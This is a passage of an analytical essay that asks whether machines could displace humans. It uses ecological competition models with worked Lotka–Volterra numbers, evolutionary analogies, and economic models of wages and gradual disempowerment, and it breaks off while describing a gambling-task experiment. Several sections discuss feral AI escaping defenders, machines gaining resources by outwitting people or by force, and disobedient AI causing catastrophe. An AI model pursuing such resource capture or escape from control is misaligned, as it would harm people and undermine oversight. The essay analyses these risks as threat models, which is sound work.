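The outcome depended on the conditions. Waste from the bacteria in these tubes had held *P. caudatum* back, and Gause and two colleagues later found that without those bacteria it grew faster than *P. aurelia*. *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better, so either species could win, depending on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more. *P. caudatum* could also share a tube with *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's textbook illustration of the experiments, *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, explains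 that *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, while the other two species fed mainly on floating bacteria.

The winner of a competition between species can be hard to predict, even in a laboratory. Hardin reports that Thomas Park spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same species, however carefully Park controlled those conditions.

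Hardin admits that nobody can test the competitive exclusion principle by itself. If two similar species coexist, an ecologist who believes in the principle will assume that their niches differ and start looking for the difference. The principle therefore cannot show that machines will displace humans. The outcome depends on how much machines would take of what people need.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

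The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out equations for competitors whose niches overlap only partly. For humans and machines, they are:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H*[1 − (*H* + *aM*)/*K*ₕ]

d*M*/d*t* = *r*ₘ*M*[1 − (*M* + *bH*)/*K*ₘ]

- *H* and *M* are the numbers of humans and machines, *t* is time, and d*H*/d*t* and d*M*/d*t* are the rates at which the two numbers change.
- *K*ₕ and *K*ₘ are the carrying capacities, the largest number of each that the environment could support without the other.
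- *r*ₕ and *r*ₘ are the growth rates each population would have with plenty of room.
- *a* is the room that one machine takes from humans, counted in humans, and *b* is the room that one human takes from machines, counted in machines.

"Room" stands for whatever limits a population, such as food or energy. NIMBioS's *Interspecific Competition*, a guide from an American institute for mathematical biology, explains that a term like *aM* converts the size of one population into an equivalent number of the other. The human population grows while *H* + *aM* is below *K*ₕ and shrinks while it is above.

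To see whether machines can eliminate humans, suppose that machines have reached their carrying capacity and only a few people are left. The machines take up *aK*ₘ of the humans' room. If this is less than *K*ₕ, the remaining people have room to increase, so they recover. If it is more, they die out. The same test works for a few machines in a world full of humans, and together the two tests give four possible outcomes:

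| Room machines can take from humans | Room humans can take from machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *aK*ₘ < *K*ₕ | *bK*ₕ < *K*ₘ | Both persist |
| *aK*ₘ > *K*ₕ | *bK*ₕ < *K*ₘ | Humans disappear |
| *aK*ₘ < *K*ₕ | *bK*ₕ > *K*ₘ | Machines disappear |
| *aK*ₘ > *K*ₕ | *bK*ₕ > *K*ₘ | One disappears, depending on the starting numbers |

When both persist, they settle at

*H* = (*K*ₕ − *aK*ₘ)/(1 − *ab*) and *M* = (*K*ₘ − *bK*ₕ)/(1 − *ab*)

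Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or 100 billion machines, and that each human costs machines one unit of room (*b* = 1). The result then depends on how much room each machine costs humans:

| Room each machine costs humans (*a*) | Humans, billions | Machines, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.09 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 |

If one extra machine crowds humans 0.05 times as much as one extra person does, a full population of machines takes up 5 of the humans' 10 units, and people survive on the rest. At 0.2, it would take up 20 units, twice what is available. The limit for human survival is *K*ₕ/*K*ₘ, or 0.1. A small overlap with a much larger population can therefore eliminate the smaller one. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* warns about a popular textbook rule that coexistence requires stronger competition within each species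 than between them. At 0.2, one extra person crowds humans five times as much as one extra machine does, yet humans still die out because there are so many machines.

Neither growth rate appears in these conditions. According to lecture notes from West Virginia University, growth rates affect the outcome only when it also depends on starting numbers. Butler and Hendrycks strongly emphasize how fast machines improve or multiply, but in the example, machines that doubled once a century would end up with the same share as machines that doubled every year. The human decline could also be slow. If the human population can grow by at most 2% a year, roughly its record rate, set in the 1960s, the last person in the 0.2 case would die about 1,100 years after machines filled their niche.

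Regular losses change this, as Gause's sampling did. If disasters destroy an extra fraction *m* of a population each year, its carrying capacity in effect falls from *K* to *K*(1 − *m*/*r*). If disasters kill an average of 1% of people and destroy an average of 1% of machines each year, effective carrying capacity falls by half for humans, who grow by at most 2% a year, and by about 1% for machines that can grow by 80% a year, as in Binder's calculation. In the 0.05 case, the human population would then drop from 5.3 billion to under 100 million, and losses of 1.1% a year would eliminate it. Fast growth is therefore a big advantage even when both populations lose the same fraction to disasters.

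Humans currently have a head start, which matters only in the last row of the table of outcomes. For humans to benefit from it, each person would have to reduce the room for machines by more than 10 units. People don't use that many resources, but they could have the same effect by switching off machines that nobody had authorised. Ecologists call this interference, as opposed to using up a shared resource. If each person reduced the room for machines by 20 units, a full human population could stop a few machines from becoming established. But if machines became numerous anyway, people would permanently lose this protection.

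### What the equations leave out

The equations treat carrying capacities and the effects of competition as constants and allow no migration. According to NIMBioS, they also omit environmental change, disease and chance. For humans and machines, the most important omissions are law, changing niches and strategy.

A law could limit the number of machines directly. In the 0.2 case, humans disappear because machines grow to 100 billion. If governments held them to 25 billion, machines would take up room for 5 billion people and leave room for another 5 billion. The limit would have to stay below 50 billion for as long as the overlap lasted, and it would protect humans only while governments enforced it.

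Machines could also increase the number of people the Earth can support. Suppose they improved farming enough to triple the human carrying capacity to 30 billion. Even with *a* at 0.2, the populations would settle at 87.5 billion machines and 12.5 billion humans, more than the 10 billion humans the Earth could have supported without machines. The equations can represent this benefit only as a change in *K*ₕ, because they treat every interaction as harmful and cannot represent two populations that need each other.

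Unlike paramecia, people and AI systems can plan and negotiate. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, apply models from evolutionary game theory in which the competitors have strategies. In the hawk–dove game, animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves make a show of force but retreat from a real fight. If the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the resource, neither strategy takes over. For example, if the resource adds 20 points to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 100, the population settles at one fifth hawks. This helps explain why animals often threaten each other but seldom fight to the death. In the war of attrition, both sides wait, losing more the longer they do, until one gives up. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof suggest that humans and AI could develop conventions for sharing resources in this way.

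However, restraint is worthwhile only when both sides have a lot to lose. An AI system with copies elsewhere might lose very little if one were destroyed, so it would risk less in a fight than a person would. Machines can also wait without power for much longer than people can go without food. But people currently control the electricity and the repairs, which gives them the stronger position in most such contests.

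### Energy, land and minerals

The value of *a* depends on what people and machines both need. Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who thought that living things compete for usable energy from the sun rather than for the basic materials of life, which are abundant in air, water and soil. Machines fit this description fairly well. They need large amounts of copper, silicon and iron, but a human body contains only a few grams of iron and about a tenth of a gram of copper, so competition for metals would affect human industry long before it affected human bodies. Phosphorus is a partial exception, because crops cannot grow without it and some batteries contain it.

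Energy is a more serious matter. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of fuel and electricity, while the bodies of eight billion people run on less than one. Growing food takes so much land because crops turn only a tiny fraction of sunlight into food. Solar panels are far more efficient, and a large solar farm produces around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that rate, covering the Sahara would supply about 90 terawatts, and all the world's farmland and pasture about 480. A machine economy that began at today's world energy use and doubled it every year would need the whole Sahara in a little over two years and an area equal to all farmland and pasture in less than five.

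The overlap can therefore change as machines are added. While there are deserts to fill, each new machine might barely reduce people's food supply, but each one added after that could reduce it a great deal. The early years would then be a poor guide to the later ones. Machines also might not take the deserts first. Companies build data centres near power lines, water and customers, so the centres already compete with towns for electricity, although they used only about 1.5% of the world's supply in 2024.

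Populations can also compete through their waste. In Gause's experiments with two kinds of yeast, growth stopped before the sugar ran out because the yeasts were poisoning themselves and each other with alcohol. When the yeasts had access to air, alcohol explained practically all the competition between them. The equivalent for machines would be heat. If they ran on nuclear power and used 1,000 terawatts, 50 times what humanity uses now, they would add about two watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have put into the air, and machines can run in a climate too hot for the wheat that people eat.

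Machines could also live where people can't. In a prediction archived by Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined companies sending small "seed colonies" of robots into space to build factories. If a company went bankrupt and abandoned its factory, he said, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected this wildlife to turn all the material around it into more machines, which would then be a big problem for humans living in comfortable retirement on Earth.

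A separate niche protects people only as long as machines stay in it. Space has far more sunlight and rock than Earth, so machines living there would have little reason to want farmland. But they could become so numerous that even a small share of them moving to Earth would matter. If space held 10 trillion machines and one in a hundred came to Earth, 100 billion would arrive, which equals the machine population in the example.

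### The South American mammals

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) drew a loose parallel between machines and the evolution of animal intelligence, comparing industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. In his 1998 book *Robot*, he wrote that marsupials filled South America while it was cut off from the north. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems eliminated nearly all the marsupials in a few thousand years. He thought better robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, but that governments could tax robot industries and support people for a long time.

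According to *In the Wake of Invasion* (2014), more than half of South America's present mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North America's have southern ancestors. But some of the immigrants, including a large group of mice and rats, evolved into many new forms after they arrived. The number of genera therefore shows that the newcomers flourished, but it is little evidence of whether they displaced native species. Differences in land area and habitat may also explain part of the imbalance.

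Moravec's timing is badly wrong. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (2020) describes an exchange that came in pulses as sea levels and climate changed, after South America had been mostly isolated for more than 50 million years. Ground sloths had reached North America by about nine million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about seven million years ago, but the main pulses began only about 2.7 million years ago. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) treats climate change as a trigger for the migrations, so the newcomers arrived while the environment was changing, and it is hard to say which was responsible for an extinction.

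The sparassodonts, native meat-eaters related to marsupials, were the strongest candidates for competitive exclusion, and their extinction long seemed a classic example of it. They ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms, and one looked much like a sabre-toothed cat. They died out about three million years ago, and northern carnivores took over their role. However, *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (2024) rejects competition as the explanation for the extinction of the most famous species, and *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (2022) attributes the group's decline to several causes. The sabre-toothed cats once thought to have outcompeted the native species seem to have arrived after it was gone. Marsupials also survived on the continent. More than a hundred species of opossum live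 in the Americas today, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

Moravec's example is therefore weak evidence that slightly better competitors quickly eliminate worse ones. The fossils fit at least as well with the idea that newcomers moved into niches that were already emptying. Similarly, if low birth rates kept shrinking the human population for centuries, machines could, without displacing anyone, take over the land and energy that people no longer used.

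### Neanderthals and mammoths

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Competition for the same game and shelter probably played a part, since the two populations lived in similar ways. But Neanderthal groups were also small and often inbred, the climate was unstable, and some Neanderthals had children with modern humans. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor mattered. The Neanderthals' disappearance shows that intelligence, tools and a long record of survival do not guarantee a population's safety, but not how large an advantage modern humans had.

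Mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large animals died out late in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age. People hunted many of these animals and did not mainly compete with them for food. A changing climate also contributed, though its share is disputed. Large animals, like humans, breed slowly, so hunters did not have to kill many to wipe them out. If a herd can grow by at most 4% a year, killing an extra 5% every year will eventually eliminate it, even though a hunter might hardly notice the difference from one year to the next.

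Boudry acknowledges that the Pleistocene extinctions are an exception to his more optimistic view. He describes them as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species with technology and some large, dumb animals. He says that people, unlike the mammoths, would also have friendly AI systems on their side. This difference is important, provided those systems stay friendly and have enough computing power to win.

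### Parasites and malware

Boudry bases his optimism mostly on other parts of biology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. His comparison of feral AI with computer viruses also reassures him. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer, and there has been no real catastrophe in decades. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond, and he finds that very implausible.

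Parasites usually don't wipe out their host species, because they depend on it. Suppose each infected animal passes a disease to three others when all are susceptible. Once fewer than a third of the animals are susceptible, each case causes less than one new case on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Similarly, a predator that eats only one kind of prey starves when that prey becomes rare. Machines would face such a limit only if they relied on human labour. A competitor does not suffer when its rival becomes rare. In Gause's tubes, the decline of *P. caudatum* left more food for *P. aurelia*.

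Parasites and predators do cause extinctions when they can live on something else. The brown tree snake, which people accidentally brought to Guam in the 1940s or early 1950s, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds and survived on lizards and other prey. Biologists also blame a skin fungus for the extinction of dozens of amphibian species. The fungus could wipe them out because it survived on hardier species. The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* uses the replacement of red squirrels by grey squirrels in Britain as an example of competitive exclusion, but notes that the squirrelpox virus also plays a significant role. Grey squirrels carry the virus with little harm, while it usually kills red ones. Boudry's rule works best for species that have lived together for a long time and need each other, and neither condition has to hold for machines.

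The record of malware is more encouraging, because people have fought it in the same computers and networks that feral AI would use. But malware has had very limited abilities. It can spread and hide, but it can't build power stations, earn money or predict defenders' next moves. Defenders have also controlled the hardware, so they could disconnect or wipe infected computers. If AI systems ran most of the economy, disconnecting them could do more damage than many infections do. And if loyal AI systems did much of the defending, as Boudry expects, human safety would depend on a contest between two groups of machines.

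He is also too quick to treat a sudden, permanent victory as the only danger. In the 0.2 case, nobody wins a decisive battle, and the last person dies more than a thousand years after machines have filled their niche. Defenders could stop every outbreak of feral AI in that time, but humans would still disappear if authorised machines kept taking up too much of the room people need.

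## Competition for paid work

Owners of authorised machines would normally buy the land and electricity those machines use. If a company offers more for a field than any farmer can afford, it can build a data centre there. Less food is then grown, although nobody has broken a law or attacked anyone. How much people can bid depends on their income, and most working families live mainly on wages. People and machines may therefore compete for resources through the labour market, where people's wages depend on how much paid work machines leave for them.

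### Trade between unequal partners

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other output to make it than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at making everything.

Suppose a person can bake 12 loaves or make 2 tools in a day, while a machine can bake 60 loaves or make 60 tools. The machine is better at both jobs. But each tool costs the person 6 loaves of lost baking and costs the machine only one, so the person should bake and the machine should make more of the tools. At first, each splits the day equally between the two jobs. Then the person bakes all day, the machine bakes for only 40% of its day, and they exchange 6 loaves for 3 tools:

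| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 loaves, 1 tool | 6 loaves, 3 tools |
| Machine | 30 loaves, 30 tools | 30 loaves, 33 tools |

Both gain, as they would at any exchange rate between one and six loaves per tool. Making the machine ten times faster at both jobs would not change this, because it would still give up one loaf for each tool it made.

### Why the gains may not buy enough food

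The example includes only one machine and gives the person free flour and a free oven. Suppose instead that anyone can build more machines and that energy is the scarce input. The machine takes a fifth of a day to bake 12 loaves, which take the person a full day. If the machine uses five units of energy a day, it bakes those loaves with one unit. A bakery that paid the person more than the price of about one unit a day could save money by using another machine, so the wage cannot stay above that level. If the person needs two units a day to live, a full day's wage buys about half of what they need.

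Comparative advantage still holds in this case, since the person is better off earning one unit than nothing. As *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle implies that some human labour will remain valuable, but it does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
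|---|---|
| Anyone can build another machine | A scarce machine earns more than its running costs. If it could earn 20 units a day elsewhere, a fifth of its day would be worth 4 units, and the person's wage could rise that high. |
| Energy is the only scarce input | If machines also need costly chips, the person's wage can rise to cover part of that cost and buy more energy. |
| Buyers do not care who does the work | People who prefer a human baker will pay extra for one. |
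| Governments do not intervene | A tax that doubled the machine's energy bill would raise the limit on the wage to two units. |

The robot in Binder's estimates would use about 2,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity to do a person's work for a year. That is more energy than a human body needs, but people have to get their energy from food. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 77 cents a day, about a quarter of the World Bank's extreme poverty line of three dollars a day. Wages are far above this limit at present because the chips and the robot would cost far more than the electricity, and no robot can yet do everything a person can.

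### Humans and machines in one economy

The economist Anton Korinek has put this competition into a model of the whole economy. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both as "entities" that use up output to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labour in return. Total output is

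*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

where *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the labour of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity, and *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. All output goes to one population or the other.

The absorption frontier is Korinek's term for the combinations of human and machine population sizes that the economy can sustain. If an extra machine adds less to output than its upkeep costs, it leaves less for people. If it adds more, the surplus can support a larger human population, and humans and machines are symbiotic. But because *T* is fixed, beyond some point each extra machine adds less than the one before, so machines that at first supported more people could start competing with them as the number of machines grows.

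In Korinek's model, humans and machines share limited room, as two populations do in the Lotka–Volterra equations, but they can buy that room from each other. Machines could gain a larger share legally, by being more productive or saving more patiently, or they could gain it by outwitting people or using force. They would not need to be conscious to do any of this, and Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible. He proposes three remedies: a guaranteed subsistence income for everyone, some property that only humans may hold, and policies that steer technology towards helping people.

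Korinek has also written about this with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises two scenarios from their work. In one, rich people enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. In the other, superintelligent machines break away from humanity. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of scarce resources, and most ordinary people fall below subsistence.

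Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until wages barely support it. In Malthus's theory, growth stops when people can no longer feed their children. Machines with lower running costs could keep multiplying after wages had fallen below what people need. The scenarios show how people could lose out in a working market, but not how likely this is. Korinek thinks technology could make everybody better off if governments had the political will.

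### Scarce computing power

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that wages could stay high even if AI became better than people at every job. He imagines that a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for one appointment or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

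This works only while computing power remains expensive. If manufacturers could supply another unit for $100, they would keep adding units until the price fell to $100. An appointment with the human doctor is worth a fifth of one with the AI, so the doctor could then charge at most $20.

Smith replies that the price will not collapse, because a society with more AI will be richer and will find more valuable things for AI to do. He also argues that chips are hard to make, citing Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and says that something other than energy must be limiting computing power. This is weak evidence of lasting scarcity, because although newer factories cost more, their chips are so much more powerful that the cost of a calculation has fallen enormously.

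Smith agrees that people would be in danger if energy were the only limit on AI. The owners of AI could then bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He mentions the famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which cash-crop farming is thought to have made worse. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that his conclusion depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He now favours laws to stop data centres taking too much energy and land, so his position is closer to Korinek's than the essay's title suggests.

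### Scarce land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers what happens when computing power is no longer scarce. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Matthew Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. AGI adds to *L*, because machines and people now do the same work. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 belonging to a fixed supply of land, the effects are:

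| What grows | Effect on the wage |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 100-fold | Falls by 84% |
| Labour and capital both grow 100-fold | Falls by 37% |
| Labour and capital grow 100-fold, and technology improves by 58% | No change |

The first row describes a short-term danger. Companies could run millions more AI workers as soon as they had the chips, but they could not double the railway network nearly as fast. In the second row, capital has caught up, and scarce land holds wages down. Better technology can offset both effects.

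*The economics of transformative AI* explains that since the Industrial Revolution, machines and knowledge have increased faster than the number of workers, making human labour scarce and raising wages. AGI would end that scarcity. Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, possibly many years, but not indefinitely. He calculates that even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, adding machines would lower wages, and enough machines could make land too expensive for growing food.

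Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. These guesses allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people, and do not come from the formula. His argument about physical limits shows that growth must stop eventually, but not that it will stop by 2125. Growth would stop by then only in an economy like Binder's, which doubles every year and so would reach those limits much sooner.

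### Higher wages and a vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo agrees that the cost of machines would limit wages but expects the average wage to rise. Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic, models an economy in which enough computing power can do any kind of work. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck that must expand for the economy to keep growing. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it.

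Machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck job. If one of these jobs were left entirely to people, it would hold back everything else, so it would be worth using some computing power there. People may still work alongside the machines or keep some supplementary jobs. In bottleneck jobs, they earn the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over, they earn less than that. If they earned more than it cost to replace them, automating the work would be cheaper.

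In this model, the price of computing power levels off even though the supply grows without limit. Smith is therefore right that the price need not fall to zero, but the model does not support his claim that it would rise forever. Wages also level off while output keeps growing, so workers' share of income shrinks. If human labour is worth as much as 100 units of computing power and the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. When the economy has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although each worker earns as much as before.

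Restrepo expects average wages to rise because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If workers as a group would earn more there, the market is not using their labour efficiently, so in a competitive economy their total wages cannot fall below the old level. This is convincing if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, but farmers in the zone would also need land and would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that wages and rents together would still rise. That protects people who own land, but tenants who have only their wages could still go hungry.

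The transition to this economy could also be difficult. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects machines to take over jobs gradually while total wages rise. If the limit is instead knowing how to automate a task, a discovery could eliminate a whole kind of job at once. The pay of workers who had already lost all their other tasks would then drop suddenly to the cost of the machines.

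### Working horses

Horses are a difficult case for arguments that rely on comparative advantage. The United States had about five million horses and mules in 1850. Railways increased the demand for them, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and by 1915 there were about 26 million on American farms. Then tractors and trucks took over their work, and by 1960 about three million were left.

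Smith observes that horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things. But their work was no longer worth what it cost to keep them. He thinks the scarce resources were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. On farms, feed also mattered, since growing it took up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland in 1915. Owners bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter.

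Horse numbers grew for decades before they collapsed, so current employment figures are a poor guide to the long run. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread displacement, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The comparison with horses fails because people can make decisions that horses could not. A horse's owner kept everything it earned and decided whether it would breed, and horses had no control over the tractors and trucks that replaced them. People can own machines, tax them and restrict them by law, and they don't need an employer's permission to have children.

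A small tax could also replace much of the lost pay. The world now produces about $14,000 in goods and services per person each year. If machines increased this tenfold and the price of food did not rise too, a 10% tax would give everyone $14,000 a year.

### Living on property

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer even if wages collapse, because wages are only one kind of income. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labour. But their point about income is sound, since many retired people already live on investments and pensions.

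Many people own very little and have to save out of their wages, so they would need to acquire property before wages fell. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how much time they might have. Automation reduces the share of tasks that require people, while better tools and growth in the rest of the economy make the remaining human work more valuable. If automation cuts labour income by 5% a year, while better tools add 3% and growth elsewhere adds 1%, labour income shrinks by about 1% a year and eventually approaches zero. If better tools and growth elsewhere each added 3%, labour income would grow even as most jobs disappeared.

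Owning property at the start may not be enough either. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. The aristocracy lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years because most of the growth came from factories and railways that other people built. The essay predicts that AI will likewise create unfamiliar kinds of wealth. Spreading investments across the stock market would not solve the problem, since much of the growth would come from new companies that are not yet listed.

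A commenter on the essay objected that the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Even if the heirs did well, that may not reassure people competing with machines for a fixed supply of land. Suppose humanity's share of all wealth fell from 100% to 1% while total wealth grew a thousandfold. People would be ten times richer and could buy ten times as much of any good whose price had stayed the same. But if the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, they could afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

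### Gradual disempowerment

Taxes and laws could protect people from being outbid for land, as long as people control the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this control depends partly on people being useful. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. These needs give institutions a reason to treat people well even where formal rights are weak. If AI supplied the labour, the revenue and the soldiers, that reason would disappear. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and states that kept people in important roles would fall behind those that did not.

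Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area would make losses in others harder to resist. Voters might want to tax AI companies, for instance, but the companies could use their wealth to influence legislation. AI-written news and entertainment could also change what voters wanted. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who rarely make decisions lose the expertise to challenge them, so they could keep the vote while losing real power.

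The main historical parallel is with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs, health care and subsidies, although citizens there do have little political power, which fits the theory. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remains one, with a generous welfare state. These cases suggest that a government can keep supporting people it does not need, especially if strong institutions are already in place.

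Critics of gradual disempowerment disagree about which part of the argument fails. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxing AI labour might do less economic harm than taxing human labour, because AI systems may have no use for leisure and so would not work less if taxed. The tax argument is useful, but the appeal to voting works only if votes continue to decide policy, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

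*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but not that everyone would. If AI systems reliably did what they were told, the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite obedient AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. Whether a machine or a billionaire is in charge may make little difference to a worker who has lost both income and influence, but it matters a great deal for the survival of the species, because a ruling group of humans would presumably keep itself alive and might choose to support everyone else.

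Other critics think people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. In his view, societies notice what is happening to them, and people organise, sometimes violently. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflicts that could redirect its development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people who depend on AI are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence.

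Jedlička is right that a slow decline without opposition is implausible. But some kinds of opposition work only while people are needed. Workers can shut down a country's ports and power stations today by going on strike, but they couldn't if those ran without them. A tax on AI, or a law reserving land for food, would therefore be easier to win early, when few people had lost their jobs, although the need for it would be less obvious then.

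## Emotion as an advantage or a weakness

Feelings can give people bargaining power that calculation would not, although Butler thought machines were stronger for having no feelings to disturb them. For example, a strike costs each striker some wages, but the pay rise it wins usually also goes to those who stayed at work. A worker who calculated only their own gain would therefore let the others strike. Many people join anyway, because they are angry with the employer or would be ashamed to let their colleagues down.

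### What emotions do

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides define an emotion as a program that coordinates the mind's other programs to deal with a kind of situation that people's ancestors met repeatedly. Fear, for example, sets a priority, prepares the body to act and marks an outcome as bad. Someone frightened by footsteps behind them on a dark street stops noticing their hunger. Their hearing sharpens, their heart sends more blood to the muscles, and they may avoid that street for years.

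Animals need such programs because a purely general-purpose mind could not compute which of today's actions would leave the most descendants in the distant future, as Cosmides, Ricardo Guzmán and Tooby argue in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*.

Machines can do at least some of what emotion does for people. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that any system with several goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something more urgent comes up. A laptop does this when it saves its memory and shuts down at 3% battery. Rewards in reinforcement learning mark outcomes as good or bad. So if emotion gives people an advantage over machines, it must do something that machines cannot do as well by other means.

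### The gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks people need emotion to make good decisions. One of his patients, whom he called Elliot, still had a high IQ after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but he felt very little emotion. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort his papers, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Jarrett (2017) describes such patients as unusually cold and logical, and often paralysed by indecision.

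Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that bodily reactions, or the brain's record of them, become attached to options that have turned out well or badly. When the same option comes up again, the reaction returns as a gut feeling, which Damasio thinks can steer a choice even if the person never notices it.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 of play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses are larger in the $100 decks, so a player loses an average of $25 a card from those decks and gains an average of $25 a card from the $50 decks. Players don't know the payoffs in advance or when the game will end.

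In 1997, the Iowa group compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. They measured how much each player sweated before each choice, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the player knew. The healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and moved to the good decks, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. The patients did not sweat more before drawing from a bad deck. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

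In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa group had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out anything they are still unsure of. Maia and McClelland ran the game with 20 students and asked detailed questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students had to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

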